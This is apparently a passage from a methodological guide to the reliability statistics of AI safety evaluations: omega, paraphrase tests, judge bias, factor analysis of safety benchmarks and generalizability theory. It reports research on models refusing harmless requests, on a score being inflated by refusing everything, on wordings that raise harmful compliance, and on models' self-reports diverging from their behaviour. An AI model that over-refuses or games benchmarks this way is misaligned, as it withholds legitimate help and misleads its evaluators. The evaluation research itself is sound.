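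An earlier part of the audit had low reliability for a different reason. A judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. Repeated estimates typically differed by only 0.007, but the median rank correlation between repeats was 0.40, below the required 0.90. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The two closest estimates in a problem typically differed by less than a billionth. In simulations, averaging 500 yes/no judgments for each estimate never raised the correlation to 0.90. The choice of problems caused the low correlation, and a safety evaluation with clearly different responses would be more reliable. A tester who sees a low omega should check how much the rows differ before attributing it to noise.

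### The judge's habits

If a judge makes the same mistake on an item in every run, omega counts the mistake as signal. More runs make this worse, because averaging over them reduces the random noise but not the mistake.

In the audit's first version, the judge marked each solution A or B, with one letter meaning "correct". When Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests with the letters' meanings swapped, the judge's rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63 with the originals. Its estimated probabilities moved by a median of only 0.023, but the solutions' probabilities were so close together that this was enough to reorder them. The judge's preference for a letter differed between correct and incorrect solutions, so it could change the rankings in a way that a constant shift could not. If they had kept the letters' meanings the same in every run, this preference would have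 looked like consistent judgment. Swapping the meanings in half of the runs exposes the preference, and averaging the two versions removes most of it.

In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same 35,005 responses and agreed on 89.1% of them. The disagreements were mostly in one direction. Haiku found partial or full compliance in 2,520 responses that Llama labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only 203 times. Either judge would largely apply the same standard if rerun, so omega could be high for both even while they disagreed about the same responses. When Larsen recalculated the flip rate using only responses on which the judges agreed, it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The judges did not necessarily cause that 9.3-point difference, because the responses that judges disagree on are often borderline ones on which the model itself varies.

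The simplest check for such habits is to have a second judge label every response. If one judge labels the first three runs and another labels the last three, the errors will be correlated within each group of columns, and a one-factor fit will go wrong in the same way as in the worked example. A sample of responses also needs human labels, because two language models can make the same mistake.

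## Estimating omega from paraphrased prompts

To measure the effect of wording, the tester keeps one row per item but uses each column for a paraphrase instead of a run. She writes several paraphrases of every request and has someone check that they mean the same thing. She sends each paraphrase to the model several times, enters the average harm score in the matching cell, and fits the one-factor model to the table. Everything else stays fixed, as it does for repeated runs. To test the judge instead, she reuses saved responses and rewords the judge's instructions.

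The third paraphrase of one request corresponds to the third paraphrase of another only if the same kind of rewriting produced both. If column 3 holds a polite version of every request, its loading and average describe the effect of politeness. If the numbering is arbitrary, the columns are interchangeable, and the tester can use the simpler formula for runs. The column averages will then be nearly equal, even if wording strongly affects the scores on single items. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five numbered paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrases.

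### Checking that paraphrases are equivalent

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions using a procedure that testers could copy. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following cues to change the structure or tone. A program discarded any candidate that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining candidate asked for exactly the same information as the original, and another model checked that the two implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and confirmed 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

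Automatic paraphrases contain more errors without such filters. In *State of What Art?* (2024), human annotators accepted 90% of the reworded instructions for one benchmark and 84% for another. If errors are independent, a set of six unchecked paraphrases would have a 47% to 64% chance of containing at least one that changes the task.

The word-overlap filter matters as much as the checks on meaning. Near-copies share most of the original's wording effects, so omega counts those effects as signal, as it does when the columns are runs of a single wording, and overstates the model's stability. If a paraphrase changes the request itself, the model responds differently because of that change, and omega understates its stability by counting the difference as error.

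Messing lists what has to stay constant for variants to measure the same thing: the task or scoring rubric, the content inserted into the prompt, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, likewise notes that adding a criterion to a rater's instructions creates a different instrument.

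### When a rewording changes the harm requested

Two wordings of a factual question are equivalent if they have the same right answer, but harmful requests have no right answer, so testers need another criterion for equivalence. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests, uses three levels of rewording. The first keeps the same entities, events and actions, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop several. Only first-level rewordings count as paraphrases for estimating omega.

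The action is the easiest of these to change by accident. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs of prompts about the same named event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a cause. Only one prompt in each pair is harmful, but a program that compares topics or vocabulary could easily accept the two as paraphrases because they share most of their subject matter.

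To check a paraphrase, the tester can ask whether a complete answer to it would give the requester the same harmful help as a complete answer to the original prompt. A paraphrase that leaves out a dangerous detail fails this check. One that adds a reassuring purpose is harder to classify, because the help would be the same but a developer may want the model to take the purpose into account. The tester could put such paraphrases in a separate test of context.

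How firmly a prompt requires an answer can also matter. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) treats prompts that differ in this way as paraphrases. Models asked to judge whether a text was offensive tended to refuse more often when the prompt did not firmly require an answer, and Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under that condition. By Messing's standard, an instruction to answer changes the task, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of rewording alone.

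The judge should score every response against the original request. Otherwise a milder wording could make the same response look less harmful, and the scores would reflect the wording's effect on the judge as well as on the model. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) graded answers this way and found that the share of harmful requests that one open model answered ranged from 1.9% to 52.6% depending only on the wording. When the range is that wide, a tester should look at the worst wording as well as the average, because people who want harmful help can choose the wording that works best.

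### How many paraphrases, and how many runs of each

Repeated runs of each paraphrase keep run-to-run noise from being mistaken for an effect of wording. In the earlier example, lasting differences between items, wording effects and run-to-run noise had variances of 6, 2 and 2, so two paraphrases with one run each have a correlation of 6/10, or 0.60. The tester might conclude that wording causes 40% of the variance, when half of that is noise. Averaging five runs of each paraphrase reduces the noise variance to 0.4 and raises the correlation to 6/8.4, or 0.71. With unlimited runs, it would reach 0.75. Anand used three repeats of every measurement for the same reason.

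Run-to-run noise can be large. In Larsen's study, more than a quarter of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B got more than one label across 20 responses, although the wording never changed. If each response had come from a new paraphrase, it would have been natural to attribute the changes to the paraphrasing.

Many paraphrase studies set the temperature to zero instead of averaging over runs. This removes most of the run-to-run noise, but it can exaggerate the effect of wording on borderline items. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it complies, and the probability of complying is 51% under one wording and 49% under another. Averaged over many runs, the compliance rates would differ by two percentage points, but at temperature zero the model would always comply with the first wording and refuse the second.

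If the tester only wants a reliable average, she should use more paraphrases rather than repeat runs. With 12 responses per item, 12 paraphrases with one run each give a reliability of 6 / (6 + 4/12), or 0.95. Four paraphrases with three runs each give 0.90, because the wording effects are averaged over fewer paraphrases. Repeated runs are worthwhile when she wants to know how much of the variance comes from wording.

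Four paraphrases are the minimum for testing whether one factor is enough. In the same example, with five runs of each paraphrase, omega is 0.91 for four paraphrases and 0.96 for ten. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) uses ten paraphrases per query, a number chosen after measuring the gap between a model's best and worst scores. For Llama 2 70B, the average gap was 16.3 points with two paraphrases, 33.6 with five, 44.2 with ten and 45.5 with eleven. This gap never shrinks when paraphrases are added, so studies that used different numbers of paraphrases can't be compared on it. The variance between paraphrases doesn't systematically grow with their number, although a small set gives a poor estimate of it.

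### Omega ignores shifts in level

For paraphrases, omega's main weakness is that it ignores the columns' averages.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, each worded in four styles. In every style, 80 items never draw a harmful response, 10 sometimes do, and the remaining 10 do three times as often.

| Paraphrase | 80 safe items | 10 riskier items | 10 riskiest items | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
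| A | 0% | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| B | 0% | 15% | 45% | 6% |
| C | 0% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9% |
| D | 0% | 32.5% | 97.5% | 13% |

The columns for the four paraphrases are exact multiples of one another, so they rank the items in the same order and their true scores correlate perfectly. With 20 runs of each paraphrase, omega is 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is run-to-run noise. With one run of each, omega would be 0.80. Neither value reflects the difference in the unsafe rate, which more than triples between A and D. If a regulator's limit were 5%, the model would pass under A and fail under the other three.

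Cronbach's alpha does slightly better, but only because the loadings happen to be unequal. The riskier wordings also spread the items further apart, which makes the loadings unequal and keeps alpha at 0.94 even with unlimited runs. If each wording instead added the same number of points to every item, alpha would also be 1.

Yes/no labels from single responses at temperature zero behave a little differently. If D's harmful items include all of C's, C's include all of B's, and B's include all of A's, the order is still consistent, but the columns can't correlate perfectly because they contain different numbers of harmful labels. A and D have a correlation of 0.53, and alpha for the four columns is 0.89, which most people would still read as good agreement.

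The remedy is to report the unsafe rate under each paraphrase next to omega. The four rates here average 8%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Four wordings are too few to estimate that standard deviation precisely. If rates vary normally across wordings, its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 14.6 points. The same estimate from ten wordings would have an interval of 2.7 to 7.1 points. Generalizability theory also has a dependability coefficient, which, unlike omega, counts shifts in level as error.

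### Seven judges and three small edits

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) calculated omega across versions of a judge's prompt. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, rated summaries, dialogue, answers to users' questions and generated images. None of the tasks concerned safety. Each judge used the original prompt and three edited versions, all at temperature zero. One edit introduced typing errors into up to five important words, one added up to three line breaks, and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms, such as "evaluate" with "assess". In the data used to calculate omega, each row was a rated text or image and each column was one of the four prompts.

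Omega ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 across 20 rating criteria and seven judges. If the four columns are equivalent, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that ratings under two versions of the prompt correlate at 0.96 when omega is 0.99, but at only 0.48 when omega is 0.79, which is low for edits this trivial.

The edits are much smaller than the paraphrases discussed so far. Changing five words in instructions of a hundred words or more would fail the overlap filter that Faghih and colleagues used. Choi and colleagues chose small edits because they regard a fully reworded prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test. That is defensible if a tester will always use one prompt and wants to know whether a typing error could change the ratings. But their omegas can't show whether another tester who wrote her own instructions for the same task would get the same ratings.

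They compared omega with their own measure of prompt consistency, C_V, which varied far more, from 0.03 to 1.32. They treated values below 0.1 as acceptable. To calculate C_V, they fit a model that estimates one hidden quality value for each text, shared by all four prompts. For each prompt, they measured how widely this value varied among texts that received the same rating. C_V is the standard deviation of that spread across the four prompts, divided by its average.

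Some matched values show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

| Judge | Criterion | Omega | C_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Relevance of summaries | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Fluency of summaries | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Whether an image edit follows instructions | 0.97 | 1.01 |

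Choi and colleagues correctly conclude that omega does not fully capture variation across prompts, but C_V does not measure what omega misses. Omega measures whether texts that score high under one prompt also score high under the others, while C_V measures whether a given rating covers an equally wide range of quality under each prompt. If all four prompts produced equally noisy ratings that disagreed about individual texts, omega would be low, but C_V could still be close to zero.

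C_V can also be high when the ratings barely change. Suppose a judge gives only 4s and 5s under three prompts, but also gives one text a 3 under the fourth. The published formula adds up the spread for each rating and divides by one less than the number of different ratings used. A rating with only one text has no spread, so the sum hardly changes, but the divisor goes from 1 to 2. This halves the result for the fourth prompt and puts C_V between 0.25 and 0.29, well above the acceptable limit, while omega would hardly change. This may explain some of the high values, though a C_V near 1 needs a larger difference, such as a spread five times as wide under one prompt as under the other three.

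Neither C_V nor omega detects a uniform shift in ratings. If one prompt lowered every rating by one point, texts that shared a rating would still share one, so C_V would not change, and omega wouldn't either. To check whether rewording makes a judge harsher, a tester can compare the judge's average rating under each prompt.

### How far rewording moves answers

Most of the evidence on paraphrased questions comes from tests of knowledge. Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 scored lower, five stayed about the same and one improved.

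Although accuracy dropped, the models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9 on every benchmark. An omega with models as rows would probably have missed the drop. The ranking was stable partly because the models differed so widely, with average accuracy ranging from 0.24, about what guessing would give, to 0.87. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the drop may come partly from models having seen the original questions in training. A safety benchmark that has been public for years could have the same problem, so the tester should check whether scores on the original wording differ from those on the paraphrases before treating the original as just another column.

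*Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues, 2026), the source of the estimate of prompt effects that Messing cites, reports that changes in wording and format can alter rankings substantially. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as finding that such changes lowered the performance of frontier models by up to 12% and reversed rankings in most comparisons. This does not necessarily contradict the other result, since models with close scores can change places while the overall order holds. In their own experiments, Janeiro and colleagues reworded the answer options but not the questions. Accuracy rose by several points when they replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, which favours the right answer by design.

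Not every change of wording has a large effect. Messing tried four prompt variants on MMLU, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%.

Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same across paraphrases while the verdicts on individual questions change. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models open-ended questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, always choosing the most likely next word. Averaging over paraphrases typically changed accuracy by less than five points. But in up to 23% of cases, the verdict on the original question differed from the majority verdict over all its wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings received conflicting verdicts. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen 3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy by majority verdict as on the original questions. The two verdicts disagreed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses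 cancelled out.

In an items-by-paraphrases table, this instability would lower omega even though the benchmark score is steady. In the four-paraphrase example, omega was high but the score was unsteady. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more consistent, so these figures may well understate the consistency of current frontier models.

Fewer studies cover safety, and they measure different things. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. They took 2,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept the paraphrases that passed automatic checks on similarity, overlap and apparent risk. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts at temperature zero, but Mistral's "confusion rate" was 40.9% and Qwen's was 0.4%.

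Anonto and colleagues compute these confusion rates by comparing each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. An index combines differences in the words, in the model's predictions and in how improbable each prompt is under the model, and the confusion rate is the share of refusals whose index reaches 0.75. The accepted prompts need not be paraphrases of the refused one, so the rate is not the share of refusals that a paraphrase would reverse. The average index was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.034. Because the threshold lies just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, a modest difference in the average index becomes a hundredfold difference in the confusion rate. The index also rises as the words of the two prompts become less alike, so a high value does not necessarily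 mean a sharper contradiction. The share of paraphrase sets containing both a refusal and an acceptance would be easier to interpret.

The software that screens responses can also be sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) had Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, score several rewordings of a refusal. Each version's average safety score was between 0.96 and 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for single prompts, replacing one refusal with another changed the score by as much as 0.99. If Llama Guard were the judge in a safety evaluation, paraphrasing a request could appear to change the tested model's behaviour when the model had only refused in different words.

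## Checking that the items measure one thing

Runs and paraphrases repeat the same request, so it is reasonable to expect one factor behind their scores, but different items may not share one. When the rows are models and the columns are items, a single total measures "safety" only if models that handle one kind of request well also tend to handle the others well. A benchmark that covers self-harm, weapons and hate speech may not meet this condition. A developer can train a model to refuse every question about weapons and still leave it too permissive about hate speech, where the harm depends more on context.

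Research on models' internal activity gives some reason to expect both a common factor and separate ones. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on harmful prompts and matched harmless ones, and separates a general harmfulness signal from parts specific to each of 11 categories. But factor analysis depends on differences between models, so a weapons signal that works equally well in every model would produce no weapons factor.

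### A high omega with two factors

Suppose a benchmark has six weapons items and six hate-speech items, each standardised to a variance of 1. Two items correlate at 0.5 if they share a topic and at 0.2 if they don't. A general factor that explains 20% of every item's variance accounts for the 0.2. A group factor for each topic explains another 30%, which brings the correlation within a topic up to 0.5. The remaining 50% is specific to each item. The total of the 12 items has a variance of 56.4:

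| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 12² × 0.2 | 28.8 | 51% |
| Two group factors | 2 × 6² × 0.3 | 21.6 | 38% |
| Specific to single items | 12 × 0.5 | 6.0 | 11% |

The factors together account for 50.4, so omega total is 50.4 / 56.4, or 0.89. Omega hierarchical, which leaves out the group factors, is 28.8 / 56.4, or 0.51. Cronbach's alpha and the omega from a one-factor model fitted by least squares are both 0.86.

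None of the three high figures is evidence of a single factor. As with the six paraphrases earlier, a single factor would give the same alpha, here if every pair of items correlated at 0.34. If weapons and hate speech were completely unrelated, alpha would still be 0.78 and omega total 0.86, but omega hierarchical would be zero.

A tester who publishes one overall score as a measure of general safety should therefore report omega hierarchical. Here the score correlates at only 0.71 (the square root of 0.51) with what the two topics have in common. Omega total is the right figure for a reader who only wants an average over these two topics in these proportions. Reporting both is best, because "omega" alone could mean either.

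With only two topics, omega hierarchical also depends on the assumption that the general factor is equally strong in both. Without that assumption, the same correlations are compatible with any value from 0.51 to 0.63. Determining a single value from the data alone requires at least three groups of items.

### The checks, in order

Each cell of the table should first be averaged over several runs, because run-to-run noise can hide a real factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of yes/no responses with one true factor. The largest component accounted for only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

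The tester then drops every item that all the models pass or all of them fail, since its results don't vary between models. These items can stay in the published score, where they affect every model's score equally. Items that only one model fails are nearly as bad, since their correlations with other items depend entirely on that model.

The next step is parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues of the data with those of random data. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one independent direction in the data, and the eigenvalues of 12 standardised items add up to 12. In the example they are 4.7, 2.3 and ten of 0.5. The software generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of those in the same position in the random tables. With 200 models, the second eigenvalue of random data would be about 1.3, so 2.3 is clear evidence of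 a second factor. With 17 models, it would average a little over 2, so the second factor could easily be mistaken for chance.

Zhang and Patel's team used a rougher rule, treating the items as measuring one factor if the first eigenvalue was more than three times the second. The ratio in the example is 2.0, so it fails this rule. With one factor and the same alpha, the ratio would be 7.1.

The third check is to fit one factor, then two, then three, and compare how well each model reproduces the correlations. In the example, the one-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.34 between every pair of items, which is 0.16 too low for pairs within a topic and 0.14 too high for pairs from different topics. RMSEA measures such misfit per degree of freedom, and values below 0.05 or 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. CFI measures the improvement over a model in which no items are correlated,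 and should exceed 0.95.

If a one-factor model doesn't fit, the tester should report a subscore for each group of items. In the example, each six-item subscore has a reliability of 0.86, but the two subscores correlate at only 0.34. Two models could have the same total score while one is weak on weapons and the other on hate speech, and a buyer or regulator would want to know which weakness a model has.

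### What factor analyses of safety benchmarks have found

The largest analysis so far does not support a single factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks. They kept 5,067 of the 5,255 items after removing those without variation or valid answers. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete scores.

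| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. OR-Bench-Hard works like the reverse-keyed items discussed earlier, and its negative correlations suggest that a general readiness to refuse accounts for much of the difference between models on the other two benchmarks. A developer could raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

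Averaging negatively correlated benchmarks also makes the total less reliable. The average correlation among all eight benchmarks was 0.10, which implies an alpha of 0.47. Among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation was −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised it to 0.78, which implies an alpha of 0.91, but the resulting total rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so it reliably measures strictness rather than safety. Testers therefore can't use reliability alone to decide how to combine benchmarks.

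The number of factors is less certain. One version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two, and RMSEA never indicated a close fit. A separate analysis of single items also rejected one factor, but one of its criteria selected two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion. That is sensible, because a three-factor model of eight benchmarks uses 21 free parameters to reproduce 28 correlations and would fit many datasets well.

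Another reason to doubt the third factor, "contextual harm", is that it may partly reflect the scoring method. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC define it, and they are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, which searches a response for set phrases. All four benchmarks that load on the refusal factor use language models as judges. AdvBench is an ordinary test of refusing harmful requests, so one would expect it to load on the same factor as HarmBench. An effect of scoring method would fit Khan and Hadfield-Menell's finding that changing the scorer moves unsafe rates more than changing the prompts does.

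In an exploratory comparison of five benchmarks, agreement depended on the topic. The benchmarks ranked 13 models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A model's subscore for hate therefore depends partly on which benchmark the tester chose.

Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that safety is mainly one dimension. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in 18 categories and ten languages, with ten responses to each prompt. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. XSafety had only one response per prompt, which may have weakened the common factor.

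The two results can be reconciled. MultiJail tests one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, and one judge scored all the responses. The eight-benchmark suite also covers truthfulness and needless refusals, and uses several kinds of scorer. Models that refuse requests on one harmful topic may well tend to refuse them on others, even if refusal is unrelated to truthfulness.

The choice of configurations also weakens the MultiJail result. The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models at different sampling settings. Sixteen of the configurations are versions of Grok, with unsafe rates from 5.3% to 28.1%, whereas no GPT, Claude or DeepSeek configuration exceeded 6.6%. A large gap between one family and the rest affects most items at once, so it strengthens the first factor. The ratio of 7.37 may therefore be weak evidence about whether the safer models differ along one dimension or several.

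### Few models, many items

Human questionnaires often have thousands of respondents and a few dozen questions, whereas safety benchmarks have far more items than models. Fonseca Rivera's team had 5,055 usable items and 134 models, which is a large panel for the field. Their four-factor model of individual items had about 25,000 parameters.

With so few rows, estimates for single items depend heavily on which models the tester included. To measure this, the team split the models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that separated models most sharply in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness. Statistical priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised this to 68%.

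Parallel analysis tends to find too many factors in such tables. It gave an upper bound of 22 factors when applied to the single items. Combining items into a score for each topic or benchmark before the factor analysis makes the problem manageable, and here it reduced thousands of columns to eight. This assumes that the items within each topic measure one thing.

Even a simple correlation is hard to estimate precisely from a very small panel of models. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, reports a rank correlation of 0.56 between models' scores for dangerous knowledge and for defence against harmful requests. With only about a dozen models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.88, so the two scores could be almost unrelated or strongly related.

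### Authoritarian attitudes in 17 models

AuAu, the benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, is one of the few evaluations with published values for both omegas. Einwiller and colleagues gave each model 15 questionnaires and stacked its ten repetitions as separate rows. These are some of their results when models chose from fixed answers:

| Questionnaire | Alpha | Omega hierarchical | Omega total | CFI |
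|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| KSA3 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| RWA3D | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| BDW | −0.20 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

KSA3, which has three statements each on aggression, submission and conventionalism, nearly matches the worked example. Its total score looks reliable by alpha or omega total, but only about half of the variance comes from a general authoritarian factor. D has an omega total of 0.97 but fits a one-factor model badly.

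BDW, a measure of belief in a dangerous world, has a negative alpha but an omega total of 0.78. This is probably because the R function for omega, by default, reverses the scoring of any statement that correlates negatively with the general factor before calculating omega. If so, the 0.78 applies to a different total score from the one used in the evaluation. A second reliability estimate for BDW, from a model that doesn't reverse statements, was 0.002.

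Some cells in the published tables are empty because the calculation failed. One questionnaire, VSA, has two statements per subscale, which give only one correlation, and that is not enough to estimate any omega. The three-statement subscales of KSA3 produced values, including an omega hierarchical of 0.03 for aggression. That value is best ignored, because three correlations are too few to estimate a general factor and group factors together.

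With fixed answers, none of the 15 questionnaires met the usual standards of fit, and CFI ranged from 0.27 to 0.91. Einwiller and colleagues infer that the models' answers do not follow the factor structures found in people. That may be true, but the stacked rows would make even a correct model fit badly. Both fit indices depend on the chi-square statistic, which should roughly equal the degrees of freedom when a model is correct. In AuAu it was typically 4.7 times the degrees of freedom. With r repetitions that correlate at ρ, stacking multiplies the statistic by about 1 + (r − 1)ρ², so ten repetitions with a correlation of 0.64 would produce a ratio of 4.7 even under a correct model.

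### Self-descriptions from 25 models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, handled repeated runs more carefully. The questionnaire asks models about their own habits, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered its 240 agree/disagree statements 30 times. The factor analysis used 15 of each model's runs and weighted each one by 1/15, so that every model counted once.

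Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. Contreras judged most to be artefacts and chose five after comparing five- to nine-factor solutions, then kept the 100 statements that each loaded clearly on one factor. Omega, calculated from each model's average answers, was 0.942 for guardedness (caution and refusal), 0.935 for boldness and 0.947 for verbosity. These values are high partly because Contreras kept only statements with high loadings.

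Contreras could not compute omega for the other two factors, responsiveness and deference, and attributes this to the estimation procedure's limit on the number of items. Those two scales have 29 and 26 statements, while the other three have 19 or fewer. The data cover 25 models, so only the two failed scales have more statements than models, which the usual form of maximum likelihood can't handle.

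The overall fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.53 for the strict five-factor model and 0.65 for a looser one. Contreras relies on the close match between factors from the first 15 runs and the last 15. But both halves come from the same 25 AI models, so the match mostly shows that averages over 15 runs are stable. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test, which most factors passed. Without OpenAI's four models, however, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, below the 0.95 that counts as equivalent.

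High internal consistency can also come from answers that are too coherent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real employees. They found that the models varied their answers less than the employees did, and they warn that such coherence inflates both alpha and omega.

Contreras compared the models' self-reports with human ratings of a sample of their responses to ordinary user requests. The average correlation between matching self-reports and ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, the factor closest to safety, it was −0.14. Human and model judges' ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.63, so noisy ratings do not explain the mismatch. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports put it far below average on guardedness, but the human raters placed it slightly above average. The guardedness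 scale has an omega of 0.942, so it measures self-reported caution very consistently, but it does not predict how cautious models are in use.

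## Splitting the variance by source

Omega has only one error term, so a tester can't use it to decide whether to add runs, paraphrases or items. Generalizability theory provides a separate variance estimate for each source of error. Cronbach and three colleagues published the first full account of the theory in 1972. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as an extension of classical test theory.

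### The variance components

Suppose a tester gives several models the same items. She rewrites every item in the same few styles, such as polite, terse and formal, so that each style is one paraphrase of the whole benchmark. She then collects several runs of every combination of model, item and paraphrase. Each combination is a cell, and every score in it has nine parts:

X = μ + m + i + w + mi + mw + iw + miw + e

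μ is the overall average, and m, i and w are the effects of the model, the item and the wording. Combined letters are interactions, which are what remains after adding up the separate effects. If a polite paraphrase raises the average unsafe rate by two points but one model's by ten, the extra eight points are mw, the interaction between that model and that wording. The last term, e, is run-to-run noise.

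The variance of each part is a variance component. The theory assumes that the parts are unrelated, so the components add up to the total variance of a single score. In this invented example, a harmful response scores 100 and a harmless one 0, which makes the averages unsafe rates in percent:

| Component | What it measures | Squared points |
|---|---|---|
| V(m) | Differences between the models' average unsafe rates | 100 |
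| V(i) | Some items are riskier than others for every model | 150 |
| V(w) | Some paraphrases are riskier than others for every model | 15 |
| V(mi) | Particular models are weak on particular items | 200 |
| V(mw) | Some models react to a paraphrase more than others do | 25 |
| V(iw) | A paraphrase changes some items more than others | 10 |
| V(miw) | One model reacts to one paraphrase of one item | 100 |
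| V(e) | Run-to-run noise | 300 |

Such labels have a total variance of 900 when 10% of responses are harmful, and differences between models account for only a ninth of it.

Software estimates the components from averages. The variance of the models' overall averages, for example, includes V(m) and any variance from interactions and noise that averaging has not removed. Analysis of variance sets each observed variance equal to the sum of the components it should contain and solves the equations. When a component is close to zero, its estimate can be negative, and Anand reports such components as zero. Restricted maximum likelihood is slower, but it avoids negative estimates and can handle missing responses.

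With only one run per cell, no method can separate V(miw) from V(e). Suppose a model that usually refuses an item gives a harmful response to its polite version. It might comply with that version every time or only one time in ten, and the label from a single run would be the same in both cases. The analysis can report only the sum of the two components, here 400. If the tester also uses only one paraphrase, the sum includes V(mi) as well and rises to 600. In the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter's simulation of the models-by-items case, single trials badly inflate the estimated interaction, which approaches its true value only as more runs are added.

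A second run separates the interaction from the noise because two responses in the same cell share the interaction but not the noise. If their labels disagree in 6% of cells, the noise variance is half of that, 0.03, or 300 in squared percentage points. Subtracting this from the combined 400 leaves 100 for the interaction. The tester can repeat just a random sample of cells and still get an unbiased estimate of the noise variance.

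### One coefficient for ranking, another for levels

Suppose the published score averages I items, W paraphrases and R runs. Averaging shrinks each component according to how many separate draws of it go into the score. If the tester only wants to rank the models, the error variance is:

V(δ) = V(mi)/I + V(mw)/W + V(miw)/(I × W) + V(e)/(I × W × R)

V(i), V(w) and V(iw) are missing because all the models face the same items and paraphrases, so these effects shift every score equally. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that remains for real differences between models:

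G = V(m) / [V(m) + V(δ)]

The shifts do matter when a regulator compares a score with a fixed limit, so the absolute error variance includes them:

V(Δ) = V(δ) + V(i)/I + V(w)/W + V(iw)/(I × W)

Replacing V(δ) with V(Δ) in the formula for G gives the dependability coefficient, Φ, which can never be higher than G.

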